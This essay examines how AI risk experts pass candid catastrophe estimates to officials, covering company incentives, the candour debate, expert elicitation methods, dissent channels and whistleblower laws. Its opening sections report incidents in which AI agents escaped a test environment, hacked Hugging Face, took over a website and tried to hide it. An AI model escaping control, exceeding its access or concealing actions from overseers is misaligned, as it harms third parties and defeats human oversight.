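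Employees may also fear punishment for sharing facts. OpenAI dismissed researchers for allegedly sharing information about AI agents that had escaped the company's control, according to Dugan in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. Dwyer told the New York council that she had not been involved and did not know whether that was why they were dismissed. She said OpenAI had strong policies against retaliating when employees reported safety concerns.

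Companies have kept such facts from the public too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported that other OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in May, and that OpenAI officials had known for weeks before this emerged in September. Kokotajlo told the Senate that OpenAI let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate only one of several incidents and gave it just six days on site. Even a frank outside adviser who lacks these facts may give officials an estimate that is too low or too high.

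Competition can give a company reason to stress AI's dangers in public or to play them down. A company that calls the danger grave invites rules that could slow it down while Chinese rivals catch up. But it might gain from rules that also bound all its rivals, especially if it could afford to comply and smaller companies could not. Companies also feared that agreeing among themselves to slow down would break competition law, which gave them a reason to ask governments to act.

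Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares to the public, and a frightening statement could put off investors or bring in regulators. David Sacks, who chairs a council of science advisers to Trump, wrote that Anthropic's share offering must wait until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. But investors can also sue a company that hides a serious risk from them, so an offering can encourage disclosure as well as discourage it.

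### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some sceptics think AI companies talk about human extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reported this view and Coxon's denial that his warning was a "marketing stunt". Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suggested that some of the September statements might reflect marketing pressure before the companies sold shares. Other critics suspected Anthropic and OpenAI of seeking regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors.

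Marketing can't be the main source of the warnings. Altman called machine intelligence a threat to humanity's existence before OpenAI existed, and Russell had no AI product to sell when he testified to the Senate. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, most of whom had no connection with Anthropic, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or a similar outcome was 5%. Six of the people interviewed for the New York Times report said some workers were urging executives to pause development, which would delay the products the warnings supposedly advertised.

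A sincere warning can still help the speaker's company. Anthropic has long presented itself as the more responsible company, and a senior employee who speaks frankly about danger supports that image. The September warnings did not prevent its share offering, which The New Voice of Ukraine described as a record debut. Officials can't judge an estimate by whether the speaker's company benefits from it. It would be better to compare it with estimates from specialists who own no shares in AI companies.

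Some prominent specialists reject the warnings altogether. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that the idea of AI threatening humanity's survival was "complete B.S." He argued that language models could not reason or plan well and that intelligence does not by itself create a desire to dominate. The first argument has become much weaker since OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face and tried to conceal it. The second is still disputed. Meta had a commercial interest in avoiding strict regulation, but that does not prove LeCun was insincere, just as Anthropic's share offering does not prove Hubinger was.

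In 2023, Marcus pressed Altman to reveal his worst fear, but Marcus himself did not share the fear of extinction in 2026. He thought that cyberattacks and disinformation were serious risks but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill all humans.

Opinion inside the companies was divided as well. In November, Axios interviewed more than 20 people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's account, some experts were convinced that people could keep control of much more capable AI, while others wanted to pause the training of new models. Executives and ordinary researchers also disagreed about how fast to proceed.

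### Briefings without a public record

Officials receive much of their advice about AI in private. At the 2023 hearing, Blumenthal thanked Altman and an IBM executive for meeting privately with senators to help guide their work. Altman may have answered the question about his biggest nightmare more fully at those meetings, or the senators may not have asked it.

On 15 September 2026 Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, discussed AI safety risks with Michael and Lutnick by video, according to unnamed sources. Anthropic declined to comment. The Pentagon, which had blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over military uses of its models, said only that it kept in touch with AI companies and had not changed its position on Anthropic.

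The next day Hinton and other specialists briefed members of Congress behind closed doors at Sanders's invitation. Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) had reported that the speakers would include Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident. According to HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), nobody testified under oath or kept an official record because it was a briefing rather than a hearing. Only one Republican senator attended.

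Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress had "maybe a year" to introduce safeguards. He was evidently willing to alarm people in public, so there is little reason to suspect that he held back in the meeting. There is more reason to suspect this of company briefers, because what they say in private could bring regulation or affect a government contract. Brown could have told Michael and Lutnick about Amodei's 25% estimate, the finding that current models posed a low risk, or both. Outsiders cannot tell which without notes from someone who took part.

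## The dispute over whether advisers should say all they believe

An adviser may soften a warning to protect her career, or because she thinks a milder message will achieve more. Specialists in AI policy have argued about this since at least 2023, mostly in essays and the comments beneath them. Part of the dispute is moral, but both sides also predict how officials will react, and there is evidence on some of these predictions.

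### The case for restraint

In a 1989 interview with Discover magazine, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider said that scientists must include every doubt and caveat, but that as people who want to prevent harm they also need public support, which tempts them to offer frightening scenarios and leave out the doubts. He thought each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that meant being both. Critics often left out that last remark when they quoted him. In his example, the effective message was more alarming than the whole truth, whereas many AI advisers have assumed that it is less alarming.

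Advisers who favor holding back worry mainly that an extreme demand will make a modest one less likely to succeed. Suppose a specialist thinks a technology carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. A modest rule would cut the risk to 8%, and it has a 40% chance of becoming law if she asks for nothing else. A ban would cut the risk to 2%, but asking for one would make her look extreme and lower the modest rule's chances to 30%. If she asks only for the modest rule, she reduces the risk by 0.8 percentage points on average. If she asks for the ban and falls back on the modest rule, the average reduction is about 0.67 points when the ban has a 1% chance of passing and about 0.82 points when it has a 3% chance. The better choice therefore depends on a difference in the ban's chances that is too small for any adviser to estimate.

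This argument concerns what she asks for, not what she says she believes. She could tell the minister that the risk is 10% and still request only the modest rule. To justify hiding the estimate too, she would have to think that hearing it would make the minister trust her less, as a warning does in Morris's model.

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke described four roles for experts. A "pure scientist" publishes findings and leaves others to apply them. A "science arbiter" answers officials' factual questions, an "issue advocate" argues for one policy, and an "honest broker" sets out the available options and what each would do. An arbiter or a broker may keep her policy preference to herself, but neither role justifies understating a risk. Pielke also criticised "stealth" advocates, who push a policy while claiming only to report the science. An adviser who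 talks about AI-assisted terrorism mainly because she hopes the resulting rules will slow AI down comes close to stealth advocacy.

In a 2018 article on trust and science communication, the philosopher Stephen John made the more radical argument that scientists have no general duty to be sincere, open or transparent with the public. He argued that many people have a mistaken picture of how science works, so openness about its ordinary workings can destroy trust that scientists deserve. Listeners also usually need to know what the field has established to a high standard, rather than what one scientist believes. On his view, a specialist whose 10% estimate is largely a hunch could leave it out of a public statement.

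John's argument works best where a field has firm results. No estimate of an unprecedented catastrophe would meet a high standard of proof, so applying his view to such risks could leave officials with no estimates. A minister, unlike a newspaper reader, can also ask an adviser what a hunch is based on and give it less weight than a measurement.

### The case for candour

In *Lying is Cowardice, Not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023) criticised holding back one's beliefs, on moral and practical grounds. Both men later worked on the campaigns of ControlAI, which briefs lawmakers about extinction. They wrote that too many people had told them progress towards AGI should ideally stop, yet planned to advocate only what seemed feasible in order to be taken seriously. In their view, hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, even if every sentence is true.

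Leahy and Alfour's practical argument was that if ten specialists want development to stop but nine publicly support only limited safeguards, officials will conclude that the tenth is an extremist. They said this had happened to them, and gave the example of "responsible scaling policies", in which AI companies promise to add safeguards or pause if their models become dangerous enough. In their account, specialists praised these policies much more loudly than they stated their belief that development should stop, and companies then used the policies to make a moratorium look extreme. This resembles pluralistic ignorance, except that some of the people involved knew that others agreed with them.

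Several people disputed the facts. The essay had accused Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, of "the loudest silence". He replied that he had never hidden his views and often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, though he usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. Another commenter doubted that the people the essay criticised held the simple belief it attributed to them. The commenter argued that they could sincerely prefer well-enforced safeguards to a badly designed pause, because a pause in training larger models might achieve little if chips and methods kept improving. A third compared the issue with climate policy, saying that scientists had helped by stating that warming was real, but that pressure on them to endorse particular remedies had done harm.

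The essay also accused advisers of lying "for personal gain", but an adviser who seeks influence to prevent a disaster may be mistaken without being selfish. Leahy and Alfour's evidence came from private conversations, which they did not count or describe individually. This evidence makes it likely that some specialists hid their views, but not that most did.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that listeners notice when someone substitutes another concern for their real one, because the reasoning sounds slightly wrong, and that they conclude the speaker is confused or evasive. He made this argument in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He added that rules against deepfakes or terrorism would not stop companies from building superintelligence, and that there may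 be no time to lead officials gradually from familiar dangers to the main one.

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) describes a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. Soares had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but their boldest warning was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried that AI would improve itself and wipe out humanity, a process he thought could start within three years.

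At that dinner, at least, the experts had misjudged their listener. The congressional staff meetings of 2023 had given a similar impression. But Soares did not name the official, and people tend to remember anecdotes that support their view. He also reported that members of Congress had praised his book privately but that none would yet endorse it publicly. Officials evidently hide their views too, so an adviser who judges the political mood by their speeches may be more cautious than she needs to be.

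Some commenters agreed with him that advisers should not sound ashamed of their concerns, but one objected that treating a disputed claim as obvious makes listeners feel foolish and discourages them from raising doubts. Another said he could not honestly tell officials just to stop AI, because he put the risk nearer 25% than 90% and thought a badly run campaign to stop it could make matters worse. He compared such a campaign to that of Iranian leftists who demanded an end to the Shah's rule without knowing what would replace it.

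### Briefings that named extinction

ControlAI has tested one prediction, that lawmakers would refuse to listen. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meetings with more than 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. They were split roughly equally among MPs, members of the House of Lords and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. One in three publicly backed a statement that acknowledged concern about extinction and called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, even though ControlAI had been warned that lawmakers would never support such strong wording.

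The result doesn't show that candour works better than restraint, because no comparison group heard a milder message. The lawmakers had also agreed to a 45-minute briefing, often after repeated emails, so they were probably more interested in AI than those who never replied. A fairer test would randomly assign lawmakers to a briefing that mentioned extinction or one that opened with a more familiar danger. A difference between one in three and one in two could easily be due to chance with 35 lawmakers in each group, but that would be unlikely with 140.

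The way García Martínez delivered the warning also limits what the briefings can prove. She advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction, because lawmakers will ask for a justification that a policy adviser lacks the authority to give. She instead began with the 2023 statement by scientists and company leaders and handed over the list of signatories. The briefings therefore tested whether lawmakers would accept a warning from Nobel laureates, but not whether an adviser could volunteer an unusually high estimate of her own and keep her credibility. ControlAI's statement also gives no probability, so a lawmaker could sign it while thinking that extinction was very unlikely.

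ControlAI's Andrea Miotti (2026) later reported that about half of the UK lawmakers the group briefed went on to back its campaign, which had more than 110 supporters and had led to two debates in the House of Lords. By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries. The rise in support from a third to a half might reflect a better pitch or more news about AI. Earlier signatures may also have made it safer for others to sign, as in Kuran's threshold model. In the United States, ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff, but it does not say how many support its position.

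In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, Alfour (2026) argued that these results showed that worries about respectability were groundless. He said AI policy groups kept finding sophisticated reasons not to tell lawmakers about extinction, each defensible on its own but together amounting to avoidance. He thought persuading lawmakers was the easiest step, because they already care about staying alive. In his experience, the hard parts were getting their attention and finding something each of them could do.

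A critic counted only 35 of the 650 MPs, about 5%, on the list of supporters. A parliamentary motion about the dangers of AI chatbots had the support of 33 MPs that same month. The critic also searched for statements about AI by five of the signatories and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. Alfour answered that he had set out to show that experts were wrong about what politicians could bear to hear, not to prove how effective ControlAI was. The signatures support that narrower claim. They are much weaker evidence that lawmakers will pass a law that is expensive or loses them votes, and a planned British AI bill had stalled by the summer of 2026.

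Alfour wrote that before ControlAI led with extinction, it ran short campaigns on several subjects, including deepfakes, partly to get its funding going. One commenter called the deepfakes campaign misleading and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it had misled anyone and pointed to the harm deepfakes do through fraud and sexual abuse. The commenter's suspicion illustrates Soares's warning that listeners may doubt the motives of people who campaign on a lesser danger, even if that danger is real.

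### Why a failed bill fits both readings

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. Legislators had weakened it before passing it.

Soares had advised the bill's drafters to say much more explicitly that AI threatened extinction and to propose tougher rules. According to him, a friend who helped write the bill saw the veto as proof that this advice was wrong, because the bill had already been slightly too controversial and a milder one might have become law. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He noted that the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance had attacked AI regulation as a gift to China or to established technology companies. He thought they had missed the point about extinction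 because the drafters had not made it, and that modest reporting rules made no sense as a response to such a threat.

Both readings predict that a moderately strong and moderately frank bill would fail, so the bill's failure doesn't show which is right, as Soares acknowledged. Newsom's stated reasons don't either. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. He could have meant that the law should be stronger, or he could have been making an excuse for not having one.

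A critic asked Soares who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been tougher, given that AI companies and investors had lobbied against it. Soares had no firm view on whether a blunter bill would have been more likely to pass. He recalled telling the drafters that it would be less likely to pass but would improve the public debate, though he admitted that hindsight might have distorted his memory. The two sides therefore disagreed less about the bill's chances than about whether a blunter bill would be worth proposing even if it failed. A failed bill may help a later one if legislators learn from it what the danger is, but may hurt a later one if they conclude that its supporters are extremists.

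In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill from the same state senator, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. This fits the friend's reading somewhat better, since the weaker bill became law. But AI had become more capable in the meantime, and the first bill may have made the second easier to pass, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the milder terms mattered.

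### Whether alarm backfires

Tests of public messages give some support to advisers who hold back some of what they believe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, describes a randomised trial by the research group Social Change Lab in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms. The trial scored each harm by how willing it made them to act. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14.

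These studies measured whether a message makes citizens sign petitions or protest, which advisers do not need ministers to do. The entrepreneur made a similar distinction, recommending that public campaigns talk about concrete harms while praising ControlAI's work with parliamentarians. A message can also fail to mobilise people without making them trust the speaker less.

Some people also fear that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Warnings of catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. According to the University of Zurich, these were the first systematic data on the question.

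*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports surveys of a Harvard audience that heard Soares argue in March 2026 that superintelligence would kill everyone. His blunt message did not repel them. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimate of the risk, 6 lowered it and the rest did not change it. Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs.

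But the audience had chosen to attend, no comparison group heard a milder talk, and Soares helped write the study. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, so the results would not show whether the talk had put them off. The study is evidence that a frank speaker can persuade interested strangers, but it is weaker evidence that an adviser can persuade a sceptical minister.

Warnings about AI might also do harm outside government. PauseAI, an activist group, condemned an attack linked to a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in its online forum. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested that such an attack may have been foreseeable given how a small technical community had warned of the danger. This is a reason to speak carefully in public, but it has little bearing on what an adviser tells a minister in a closed meeting.

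### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

An adviser may be willing to give a grave estimate but fear that an honest range will make her look ignorant. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, examined that fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one, participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others saw no range but read that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

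The table gives the combined results of the four experiments, in standard deviations, compared with a bare number.

| What participants saw beside the number | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A statement that it could be higher or lower | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a numerical range slightly reduced trust in the number and had no clear effect on trust in the people who produced it, while a vague statement of uncertainty reduced trust in both. In an experiment on immigration figures, people's attitudes to immigration did not change how they responded to uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues then ran a trial on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers rated a story about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the headline rate of 3.9% did not measurably reduce their trust in the figure or in the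 statisticians.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same among 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid-19 pandemic. They told participants that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and gave some of them a range of 10% to 34%. In a second experiment, with 2,309 people in Britain, numerical ranges did little harm to trust even when the figures were projections of future deaths. Projections are closer to what advisers present, since most warnings are about the future.

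Hiding doubt can lead to a greater loss of trust later. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) showed 328 British adults either a confident or an uncertain government announcement about how well Covid-19 vaccines worked, then gave them conflicting information. Those who had read the confident announcement lost more trust in the government. The British agriculture ministry's assurances that beef was perfectly safe had a similar effect on a much larger scale.

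Recommending action may also be less risky than advisers think. *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings* (2023), a randomised trial, found that readers' trust in a scientist did not fall when a post about research also said what ought to be done. The penalty that Alabrese and colleagues found for scientists' political posts may therefore come more from taking a political side than from giving advice.

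Together, these experiments are a good reason to prefer "about 10%, perhaps 2% to 30%" to "a real possibility". They do not show that an adviser can say 10% without losing trust. Participants read about unemployment and hospital care, for which official bodies had data, and the experiments varied how openly uncertainty was stated, not how frightening the text was. A range of 2% to 30% also rests on judgement, and its top figure is 15 times its bottom one, compared with about three times in the hospital example. No one has tested whether ministers trust an adviser less after hearing such an estimate.

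### Answering a question and volunteering a view

Much of the argument in the comments on Leahy and Alfour's essay was about when silence becomes deceit. Eli Tyre, a commenter who had spoken to a number of people in AI policy, thought many of them said only things they believed but left out beliefs that sounded too strange. For example, they might warn officials that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons but not mention that AI might escape human control. He would say they had lied only if someone asked them directly about losing control of AI and they implied the risk was lower than they thought.

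Commenters then tried to apply this standard to testimony from a 2023 Senate hearing. Senator Gary Peters had asked about apocalyptic risks from AI, and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government, had said it was a very difficult question and that he did not know. One commenter thought this would count as a lie by Tyre's standard. Another watched the recording and pointed out that Peters had ended by asking how fast AI was advancing and when the graver problems might arrive, so Matheny may only have been unsure about the timing. A third thought he had avoided the question without lying. The charge of dishonesty fails because nobody produced a private estimate that contradicted his answer.

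Almost nobody in the dispute defends giving a false answer to a direct question. If a minister asks for the probability of a catastrophe and the adviser believes it is 10%, she should say 10%, along with any doubts she has. John's argument does little to excuse her from doing so, because the minister has asked for her own judgement, not the settled view of her field.

A duty to volunteer is harder to define. An adviser who raised every fear at every meeting would waste officials' time, and a committee member has to respect the committee's remit. Since a Supreme Court judgment in 2015, British doctors have generally had to tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, even if the patient does not ask. By the same test, an adviser who believes a technology has a 10% chance of killing millions should tell a minister so, even if she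 is briefing him on its effect on jobs, because he would probably decide differently if he knew. She could leave out a risk of one in a billion.

The comparison is imperfect, since a patient usually relies on one doctor while a minister hears from many advisers who disagree. An adviser should therefore add a sentence on how far her estimate differs from her colleagues'. She can do all this in private and keep her job. That would satisfy Leahy and Alfour's objection to misleading officials but not their argument about coordination, because when specialists stay silent in public, their colleagues and all the officials who were not in the meeting have to guess what they think.

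## Arrangements meant to bring candid estimates to officials, and how they have performed

An adviser with an unusually grave estimate is more likely to give it if someone asks her for a number before she hears her colleagues' views. Researchers have developed procedures for collecting estimates this way, and governments have other arrangements for specialists whom nobody asked or who fear for their jobs. Some of these arrangements have decades of results, while others are untested theories or very new laws.

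### Estimating alone, then revising

Australian researchers developed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) during a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. A facilitator first turns the official's worry into a written question whose answer could be checked against events, such as "Will this technology cause an accident that kills more than a million people within ten years if the safety rules stay as they are?" This records the event, the period and the condition before anyone can leave them out.

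Each expert answers alone, giving the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then her best estimate. The facilitator shows the group all the answers without names. The experts discuss what evidence could justify the highest and lowest figures, but they don't have to agree or say which answer was theirs. Each then gives a second estimate in private, and the facilitator averages these. If the hypothetical team from the laboratory kept its original estimates, the minister would receive an average of 3.8% and a range of 1% to 10%, instead of "low but cannot be excluded".

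This procedure reduces the pressure to agree with whoever spoke first, much as simultaneous voting did on the FDA's drug panels. In a 2018 study, Hemming and colleagues tested it by having 76 people in eight groups predict 14 future events and conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' pooled answers were almost always better than individuals' answers, and they improved further after discussion and a second estimate.

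Discussion may do less to settle disputes about rare catastrophes. In the 2022 forecasting study by Karger and colleagues, AI experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments for months, yet their estimates of the risk from AI hardly converged. This suggests that people can resist pressure to conform when they answer privately, but the study left officials with two very different estimates.

The second round can still pull a lone pessimist towards the majority. If the facilitator publishes both rounds, an official can see that the highest estimate fell from, say, 10% to 3% and ask which argument caused the change. Anonymity is also weak in a team of five because members may recognise one another's opinions.

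### Testing the experts first

A simple average of experts' estimates gives a poor judge of probabilities as much influence as a good one. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, described an alternative in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Experts first answer test questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't. For each question, each expert gives a middle estimate and a range that she thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

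Suppose two experts each give 90% confidence ranges for 20 test questions. The first expert's ranges contain the true value 17 times. An expert whose ranges deserved 90% confidence would do that badly or worse about a third of the time, so this result is no cause for concern. The second expert's ranges contain the true value only 9 times, which would happen by chance less than once in a million. Cooke's method would give the second expert little or no weight. It also checks whether the truth falls above an expert's middle estimates about as often as below them, and it gives more weight to narrow ranges if they are accurate.

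Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that used the method and found that about seven in ten of the 320 experts gave ranges that fitted the true answers to the test questions poorly. They also set each expert's weight using some of the test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Weighting by performance beat a simple average in 26 of the 33 studies. An earlier check by Robert Clemen, on fewer studies, had found no clear advantage.

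Researchers have also used the method to estimate the rapid ice loss that the IPCC left out of its 2007 sea-level projections. In 2019 Bamber and colleagues combined the judgements of 22 ice-sheet specialists. The combined judgements implied a 5% chance that seas would rise by more than about 2.4 metres by 2100 if the world warmed by 5°C. The IPCC used this study in its 2021 report when describing how high seas might rise.

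When a technology has no history of disasters, the questions used to test experts' accuracy have to come from related subjects. An expert who accurately estimates how fast AI models will improve may still be a poor judge of whether they will escape control. The tests also don't ensure that experts are candid about the risk of catastrophe. An expert gains influence by answering the test questions honestly, but nobody can score her estimate of the catastrophe, so she can still misstate it to protect her career.

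### Counting conflicts of interest without naming who has them

Officials may also distrust advisers with ties to the industry they are assessing. In *Anonymous Accountability*, Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026) asked how much a government should publish about such ties. They proposed keeping every expert's name on her advice, but telling the public only how many panel members have ties favouring each conclusion, not which ones.

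In the model, each expert reports "safe" or "dangerous", and the two answers are equally likely to be true. She has some evidence, which may be wrong, and a tie that favours one answer. If she gives the other answer, she loses something, perhaps a consulting contract. The experts report at the same time, and an auditor publishes information about their ties only afterwards. Eventually everyone learns the truth and judges each expert's ability by her report.

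Publishing every panel member's ties gives a biased expert an excuse for being wrong. If a scientist with industry funding wrongly says "safe", people blame her funding, so the mistake does little damage to her reputation for ability and she has less reason to follow her evidence. Keeping all ties secret removes the excuse, but readers then can't tell how far ties shaped the panel's advice.

Publishing the count avoids both problems. Suppose that on a panel of 20, ties lead 12 members towards "safe" and 8 towards "dangerous". If everyone followed their ties, 12 would report "safe". If only 9 do, at least three members must have reported danger against their own interests, which an official should take seriously. Lukyanov and Salakhov proved that, for any given behaviour by the experts, the count and the named reports together give as much information about the danger as a full list of everyone's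 ties would.

They also considered a large panel where hardly anyone follows their evidence when it conflicts with their ties, and compared how strongly each rule rewards an expert who does.

| What the public learns about ties | Relative strength of the reward |
|---|---|
| Who has which tie | 1 |
| Nothing | 4 |
| How many members have ties on each side | 5 |

In small panels the count reveals too much about individuals, and it gives a stronger incentive than secrecy only in panels of ten or more. The main theorem identifies narrow conditions in which some experts follow their evidence under the count, but all would follow their ties under the other two rules. If members read the evidence correctly 70% of the time, the paper's formulas guarantee this benefit only for panels of more than 40 whose members' concern for reputation falls within a small range. For a committee of twelve, the guarantee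 requires members who are right less than about 60% of the time. Even then, there is another possible equilibrium in which all members follow their ties.

The count gives experts some reason to follow their evidence even for rare catastrophes, where the truth may never emerge, because each report that goes against a tie makes others more believable. The other two rules give experts almost no such reason when these reports are rare. Lukyanov and Salakhov did not show that the count's incentive is enough to make experts candid.

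No experiment has tested the proposal, and Lukyanov and Salakhov do not claim that any institution uses it. It would fail wherever people can look up who funds each expert. It also concerns ties that favour one answer, so it would not help an adviser who has no such ties but fears sounding alarmist.

### Formal dissent

Stephen Hanauer had to rely on a memo to colleagues when he objected to a reactor design in 1972. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can now object through two formal procedures. According to NRC guidance, a "non-concurrence" challenges a draft before the agency settles its position, and a "differing professional opinion" challenges a position it has already adopted. Under the NRC's rules, employees and contractors may file a differing professional opinion on any technical, legal or policy issue related to the agency's mission. A panel not involved in the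 original decision reviews the objection, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal.

The NRC's procedure for employee objections is meant to get a warning past a supervisor who would otherwise soften or ignore it. A directive from the NRC (2004) promised employees an impartial review, regular updates, protection from retaliation, and recognition if their objections proved valuable.

Staff rarely use the procedure for filing differing opinions. They filed 28 between 2004 and late 2014, and the agency decided 24 of them (NRC, 2014). A staff survey found that 15% would be unwilling to use the procedure, which the agency considered encouraging. But the agency then had nearly 4,000 employees, so 15% would be almost 600 people, about 20 times the number of opinions filed in those ten years.

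One of those objections concerned a possible disaster at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector there, argued in 2013 that new evidence about nearby earthquake faults meant the plant was not operating within its licence. He wanted it shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand the stronger shaking those faults might cause. The agency reviewed and rejected his argument in 2014. Officials therefore heard the warning and had to answer it, but a dissent procedure cannot guarantee that they will act on it.

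Evidence of retaliation goes back a long way, but its extent is hard to measure. *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) found that staff strongly believed filing would harm their careers, and that some cases had gone on for years. Senator Edward Markey said a growing number of NRC whistleblowers had told his staff of systematic retaliation, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). An agency spokesman replied that not all objections ended badly, noting that the head of its risk analysis division had filed one.

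In a later NRC study, everyone who answered a 2016 survey of people who had filed differing opinions said they had been excluded from work and passed over for promotion, Utility Dive reported. That may have been only one person, because every question had a result of either 0% or 100%. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* estimated from the percentages that about nine people had answered a similar survey in 2013. With so few people filing, even an honest survey can't show how often the agency punishes them. The small numbers may also make it easy for managers to guess who said what.

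The US State Department has had a similar procedure, the Dissent Channel, since 1971. Diplomats can send a message disagreeing with policy to the department's policy planning staff, who pass it to senior officials and must reply to the sender, normally within 30 to 60 working days. The rules forbid retaliation. In most years diplomats have sent only a few messages.

One of the earliest messages sent through the State Department's Dissent Channel came from Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka, whose staff protested in April 1971 at their government's silence about mass killings by the Pakistani army. The Nixon administration recalled him. In 2017 about 1,000 people signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban. The message became public, and the White House press secretary said the signers should "either get with the program or they can go".

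On 13 July 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left at the end of August, and to call for a faster evacuation. The secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said he had read and answered the message. Kabul fell on 15 August, before the withdrawal was complete and sooner than even the dissenters had expected. The warning had reached Blinken within weeks, while Sandia's warnings about nuclear bombs took years to reach the right person.

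### What whistleblower laws cover

Employees of AI companies can't use a government agency's dissent procedure, and some have signed agreements not to criticise their employers. Lawmakers have tried to protect them through whistleblower legislation. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025. In the European Union, a 2019 directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

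| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues who can investigate |
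| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal the technology | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers |
| EU directive | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act that have happened or are very likely to happen | The employer and public authorities, or the public in limited circumstances |

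SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain behaviour by the model, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The law's special protection does not cover an engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety incidents, even if she knows more about a model than anyone else.

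These rules protect reports about events and specific dangers much better than they protect forecasts. If an employee in a covered group told the authorities that a model escaped from a test last week and that her company illegally failed to report it, all three would probably protect her. SB 53 and the federal bill would probably also cover a warning that next month's model can help design a pathogen and has safeguards that don't work. But if she says only that the systems her company will build by 2030 have a 10% chance of killing everyone, none of the three clearly protects her, because she has described neither a breach nor a specific danger.

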